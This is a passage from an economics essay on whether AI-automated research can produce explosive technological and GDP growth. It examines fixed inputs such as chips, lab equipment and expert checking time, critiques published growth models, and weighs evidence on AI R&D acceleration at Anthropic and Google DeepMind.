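The need for this became obvious in late 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff 2026, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*). If each took an expert one month to check, checking 300 would take 25 years of expert time. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same month, OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, needs in a standard model of computation. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *The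 FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that this result came with a proof checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

Hall, citing an example from Codreanu, notes that formal rules are enough to check a proof, but checking a predicted protein function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. Checking takes time in most fields, though. Among the surveyed scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

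Machine checking establishes that a theorem is true but not why it matters. After Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattice cryptography in November 2026, a panel of cryptographers still had to work out what they meant for security. The panel concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the main result does not break current American standards. As proofs become easier to produce, this kind of judgement may become the scarce input.

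Most of the acceleration in mathematics therefore comes from outside the field, from AI. Advances in mathematics also speed up later work a little. Once someone has proved a theorem in Lean, later proofs can use it without anyone checking it again, so new proofs take less work to check as the library grows. New algorithms could also speed up the computers that mathematicians use. In the standard model, the new result on the Fourier transform replaces a factor of log n with its square root, which for a million data points means about 4.5 instead of 20. This comparison leaves out constant factors, which determine whether any real computer runs faster. If AI stopped improving, mathematics would probably still progress rapidly for years, but neither of these effects looks strong enough to keep it accelerating.

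### Sorting the fields

In the table, M marks entries based mainly on measurement, and J marks entries based on judgement. The table starts with the fields whose own progress most increases the effective supply of the fixed input.

| Field | Input that is fixed | What stretches it | Does the field's own progress stretch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Factory capacity (J) and test runs of 12 to 20 weeks (M) | More transistors per wafer (M) and simulated tests (J) | Yes for capacity (M), hardly for test runs (J) |
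| Laboratory biology | Bench capacity and breeding time (J) | Cheaper sequencing (M), gene editing and automation (J) | Partly, through tools such as CRISPR (J) |
| Drug development | Suitable patients and the length of trials (J) | Biomarkers (M, though they may not explain the whole difference) and shared comparison groups (J) | Partly, one disease at a time (J) |
| Mathematics | Experts' time for checking and judging results (J) | AI and machine-checked proofs (J) | A little, through libraries of formal proofs (J) |
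| Particle physics | Accelerator time (J) | Faster computing and better analysis (J) | Hardly (J) |
| Astronomy | Telescope time (M) | Better detectors (M) and many objects per exposure (M) | Hardly (J) |

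## How should the model change growth forecasts?

Most growth forecasts extend a past relationship, which for research is usually the one between the number of researchers and the pace of progress. The data come from decades when skilled people were scarce and laboratories could buy most other inputs as they hired. If AI makes researchers abundant, another input will limit progress, and the old data may contain very little information about how fast that input's effective supply grows.

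### A forecast fitted to the old bottleneck

Suppose a laboratory's staff has grown by 30% a year for ten years and its technology by 50% a year. Its test equipment could always handle more work than the staff produced. A forecaster concludes that λ/β is 50/30, or 1.67. The laboratory then replaces its staff with automated researchers that run on a fixed stock of chips. If η is 1, r is also 1.67. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, the forecaster predicts a blow-up after ten years, as in the earlier example.

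The forecaster is right about the researchers but has ignored the equipment. Suppose it can handle twice the present research effort, and the laboratory can't get more of it. The result then depends on how far better technology stretches the equipment:

| η of the equipment | Equipment becomes the bottleneck | Technology level after 5 years (start = 1) | After 9 years | Yearly growth rate after 9 years |
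|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 32 | 100,000 | 500% |
| 0.6 | after 2.9 years | 24 | 410 | 71% |
| 0.4 | after 2.1 years | 17 | 120 | 44% |
| 0 | after 1.3 years | 10 | 33 | 25% |

The first row is the forecast. All four rows fit the ten years of data equally well. They also stay identical for the first 15 months after the switch, so a forecaster learns nothing about the equipment from a year of correct predictions.

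The error can also go the other way. Suppose equipment had been the bottleneck and its effective supply had grown by only 10% a year. Technology would then have improved by about 17% a year. A forecaster who compared this with the 30% growth in staff would estimate r at 0.56 and rule out an explosion. If robots later made equipment plentiful, that estimate would be far too low.

The same doubt applies to published estimates of r for AI software. Tadepalli's model, in which growth exploded in 49% of simulations, relies on data from years when companies were adding both staff and chips.

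### Three hundred years in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the supply of skilled researchers has historically driven and limited technological progress, and that AI will in effect multiply that supply. They use the idea production function with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, so the past growth of about 4% a year in research effort gives technological growth of 1.25% a year.

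In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years after AI matches human researchers, or about 10 million-fold in total. They calculate that technology would improve about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the old rate. An exact solution in continuous time gives about 33-fold, or 280 years.

In this basic version, research needs only thinking, so no other input can hold it back. Solving the same equation with some inputs fixed gives very different results:

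| Assumption | Rise in AI research effort over ten years | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research needs only thinking | 10 million-fold | 280 |
| The same, but the stock of chips is fixed | 10,000-fold | 130 |
| Physical inputs fixed, with a weight of 30% (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 million-fold | 170 |
| Both chips and physical inputs fixed (Cobb-Douglas) | 10,000-fold | 70 |
| Physical inputs fixed, complements with a ρ of −0.2 | unlimited | at most 110 |
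| Physical inputs fixed, complements with a ρ of −0.4 | unlimited | at most 45 |

The 10,000-fold figure comes from their own assumptions. Of the fivefold yearly growth, a factor of 2.5 comes from better algorithms and a factor of 2 from more computing power for running AI. With the chips fixed, only the factor of 2.5 from better algorithms remains.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical inputs, and accept that additional thinking would become less and less useful because equipment complements labour. But they adjust for this with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which additional thinking never stops being useful. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is roughly right for the Cobb-Douglas case. If the inputs are strong complements, no amount of thinking would produce a century of progress in a decade.

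Letting the effective supply of physical inputs grow with technology would help surprisingly little in such a short time. At a ρ of −0.4, technology less than doubles in ten years, so an η of 1 would raise the figure in the last row only from 45 years to 53. Having ten times as much equipment from the start would raise it to 95. The forecast therefore depends heavily on another of their expectations, that robots will soon build more equipment and more robots.

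In a footnote to the same paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version that Trammell suggested, in which adding researchers in parallel helps less and less. Technological growth then depends on the logarithm of research effort, and new ideas don't get harder to find. A 10 million-fold rise in effort over a decade brings growth to 19.6% a year, about 13 times an ordinary rate of 1.5%. They concede that their case is no longer clear in this version. It is weaker than 19.6% growth would imply, because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, the whole decade brings about 70 years of ordinary progress.

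MacAskill and Moorhouse's best answer is that a century of progress need not include every field. Medicine could make no progress while mathematics, computing and simulation advanced by several centuries. This is a good answer about how much people will discover, but a weaker one about income, because a field can advance enormously and add little to income.

### Sectors that improve each other's tools

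*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors, where progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

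Links between sectors can determine whether progress accelerates or slows down. Suppose software research has a net difficulty of 0.1 and chip research has a net difficulty of 0.5, so progress in each would slow down without the other. Each 1% improvement in chips speeds up software research by 0.4%, and each 1% improvement in software speeds up chip research by 0.2%. Progress accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects (here 0.08) exceeds the product of the two difficulties (here 0.05). If better software helped chip designers only half as much, the product of the cross-effects would fall to 0.04, and progress would slow down in both sectors.

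In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which is based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating only 5% elsewhere is enough for growth to reach a singularity within six years.

In those other sectors, human labour is the input that cannot grow quickly. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as tasks are automated fast enough. If automation advanced more slowly, the effective supply of labour would grow less, and the slowest-input rule would apply. If people still had to do 95% of the tasks in drug development or chip manufacturing, better software would soon have little left to speed up there. The six-year figure therefore depends on the pace of automation as much as on the strength of the feedback loops.

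### What output needs besides ideas

Output can grow explosively only if the economy also produces and uses what researchers invent. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in a year is at least 30% higher than in any earlier year. They think there is about an even chance that widespread automation and then such growth will both happen by 2100.

Their main argument concerns what happens once investment can multiply workers as well as machines. Let *a* be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that investment can multiply rise by 1%. Suppose output grows by 1%, and both these inputs and research effort grow in step with it. The inputs then add *a*% to output, and the extra research eventually adds λ/β%. If the two add up to more than 1%, the next round of growth is larger than the last:

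λ/β + a > 1

With λ at 1 and Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1, λ/β is 0.32, so growth accelerates if *a* is above 0.68. This means growth can accelerate as long as inputs that investment can't multiply, such as land, account for less than 32% of output. Their share today is usually well below that, so the argument for acceleration is hard to dismiss.

However, land and energy take a growing share of income if they are complements to everything else and their effective supply grows more slowly than the rest. Growth stops accelerating once that share exceeds 32%. Erdil and Besiroglu object that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth they still allow. This limit allows some growth, because a share of 10% would have to more than triple to reach it.

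The same review also argues that, even without new ideas, the workforce can grow explosively if companies can build AI workers cheaply enough. At the prices Erdil and Besiroglu used, about $15,000 of chips matched the computing power they assume a human brain has. If such a system could replace an average American worker, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by 30% a year. The input that could run short is chipmaking capacity. If chip factories could not keep up and chip prices doubled, the economy would have to invest 32% of its output to keep growing at that rate, or 53% if prices quadrupled.

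In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, Samuel Hammond disputes the case for explosive growth. Hammond expects the return of 0.32 to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. This is the problem of the old bottleneck again. The worry is reasonable, because the 0.32 estimate comes from a period in which research effort rose about 20-fold, and an explosion would take research effort far outside that range.

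Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria can invest its profits in making pizza more cheaply, but people eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about making pizza are of little use in making hamburgers. This counts against models in which a larger number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate, but less against Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which has no such permanent effect and in which growth accelerates because the workforce grows with output.

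The essay's most distinctive fixed input is the consumer's time. A rich collector may own many cars but still has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Hammond concludes that production can't outgrow consumption for long. Technology can increase the effective supply of time by making each hour healthier or more enjoyable, though Hammond thinks the senses set a limit. Such a limit would matter late rather than early, because world output per person is about a sixth of the American level at market exchange rates. Even growing at 30% a year, it would take about seven years to catch up.

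### Four different predictions

Two forecasters may both predict faster growth and mean quite different things. Suppose income has been growing by 2% a year and then rises by 59% over the next ten years. Each row of the table continues that decade differently:

| Prediction | What happens | Income after 30 years (start = 1) | Growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | Income ends the decade 30% above its old trend, then grows by 2% again | 2.4 | 2% |
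| Higher steady rate | Growth stays at 4.6% | 4.0 | 4.6% |
| Acceleration | Growth starts at 4.0% and blows up after 40 years | 9.3 | 16% |
| Ceiling | Growth fades, and income never exceeds three times its starting level | 2.4 | 1.2% |

Most inventions bring only the jump. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox who were designing the next copier. In principle that was a feedback loop, but it faded almost at once. Jones and Tonetti's estimates of how much infinitely productive software would add to GDP also describe jumps.

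In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, technological growth settles at a higher steady rate, even though they use the word "explosion". In their equation, it climbs to about 50% a year and stays there for as long as something else makes research effort grow fivefold a year. When research effort stops growing, technological growth fades. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about cheap AI workers also implies a steady rate, as does the middle case of Trammell's three, but Davidson and colleagues predict acceleration.

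Hammond predicts several of these in turn: a temporary, perhaps dramatic, speed-up, then a higher steady growth rate, and finally a very high but limited standard of living. The higher steady rate is inconsistent with evidence Hammond relies on, from the economist Thomas Philippon, that productivity grows by constant amounts. Hammond expects AI to make those amounts larger, but the percentage rate would still fall as productivity rises. In the model, growth by constant amounts corresponds to k = −1.

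A growth path can move from one row to another, and nearly everyone in this debate expects some ceiling eventually. Evidence that growth must end is therefore not evidence against acceleration in the next decade. Similarly, if the growth rate doubles once, that doesn't show it will double again.

### From one technology to GDP

All the equations for A describe the technology under study. The technology's effect on GDP depends on how much people spend on it, and that spending often falls as the technology improves.

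Suppose a product accounts for 5% of spending, and its makers double their productivity every year. The price halves each year, but buyers buy only 50% more, so spending on the product falls by a quarter. The product adds about 2.5 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year but only about 0.2 in the tenth, even though productivity is still doubling. All its future progress adds about 10% to GDP in total. Even if productivity became infinite within a finite time, the result would be only a one-time jump in GDP of about that size.

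Farming is the standard historical case. American farms became far more productive, and they now account for less than 1% of GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this in explaining why they forecast the growth of physical industry rather than GDP. They add that new products could make GDP hard to measure, and that factories and machines are easier to count. Erdil and Besiroglu still use GDP but require statistics that properly include new products.

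A forecaster can therefore accept an r well above 1 for AI software and still predict modest GDP growth. An r that high would lead to fast GDP growth only if robots were cheap, AI workers filled most occupations, or sectors were strongly linked.

### How long an input stays fixed

The stock of AI chips is growing quickly, although most arguments about a software intelligence explosion treat it as fixed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023.

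If the whole stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise by about 30% during the 3.4-month explosion in Eth and Davidson's example and about 240-fold over the six years of Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Treating chips as fixed is therefore a fair approximation over the 3.4 months but a very poor one over the six years. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, computing power for running AI doubles every year, which is slower than the recent trend but still a thousandfold increase in a decade.

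*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates how many AI agents all the chips sold to date could run. That capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips do this work better, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. The 4.6-fold figure already includes both the larger number of chips and the higher effective supply per chip, so a forecaster who uses it and adds an allowance for better hardware counts the improvement twice.

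Slower growth in the stock matters most if r is below 1, because the rate of progress that the stock can sustain is then proportional to its growth rate. If the stock's growth slowed permanently from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, which is about half as many doublings, the sustainable rate of software progress would eventually fall by about half.

How long an input stays fixed also depends on whose stock it is. One company can rent more chips within months, or take some away from customers, but the world has to wait for more factories and electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, excluding permits. A forecast should therefore state how long each input is fixed and for whom.

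### Faster progress at Anthropic

The observations now available from inside AI companies seem to conflict. The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

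The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the present acceleration.

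Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of this kind implies a much larger effect on researchers' labour. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so for capabilities to improve twice as fast without more compute, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If compute and labour are equally important in a Cobb-Douglas function, labour has to multiply by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra estimates that the multiplier on labour is 4 to 9.

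The multiple also has to keep rising. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so with a constant boost to researchers, growth drifts back towards its old rate. Cotra guesses that the necessary boost is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put theirs at about twelvefold.

These figures suggest that effective research labour has grown very fast, but they don't show whether growth will accelerate. In the earlier example with a β of 0.3, suppose automation suddenly raises the growth rate from 50% to 100%. If the boost happens only once and effort otherwise grows as before, progress over the following year averages 1.9 times the old rate. If research effort grows just fast enough to hold the new rate, the average is 2.0 times. If automated researchers multiply with technology and r is 1.67, it is 2.2 times. METR's interval contains all three values, so it can't distinguish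 between these cases. The three paths in the original example were also almost identical after a year.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That may happen, but one year of data can't establish that the acceleration is compounding. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration on several measures, which seemed to coincide with the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. A new method can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single step upwards, but that this is hard to argue once its unreleased models are included. This is better evidence that progress has sped up than of why it did.

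The largest difficulty is that Anthropic's inputs were not fixed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But training compute is different from the computing power researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more chips. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

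Tadepalli's model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making software improve 2.5 times as fast with no additional computing power requires 5.3 times as much labour. If researchers also have three times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had, it requires only 2.2 times as much labour. Labour's contribution might continue with a fixed stock of chips, but computing power would stop contributing.

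Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Even if the finding is right, it covers only one year at a company that can still buy chips. An inspection of the laboratory with scarce test equipment would also have found no bottleneck in the first year.

### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

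Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model scored above that trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

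The model predicts steady progress when r is below 1 and inputs keep growing. But we would also expect steady progress before automation has reached the tasks that limit research. If writing code took a fifth of researchers' time, doing it instantly would make them 25% faster. Tadepalli's model gives labour a weight of 0.55, so software progress would speed up by only 13%, which could easily go unnoticed in a noisy index. We could not infer from that small gain what happens when AI takes over the other four fifths of researchers' work.

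The company's view may also be changing. In an interview that The News International published in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two companies may differ in how much of their research they have automated, how many chips their researchers get, or how they measure progress, and none of these differences requires a different r.
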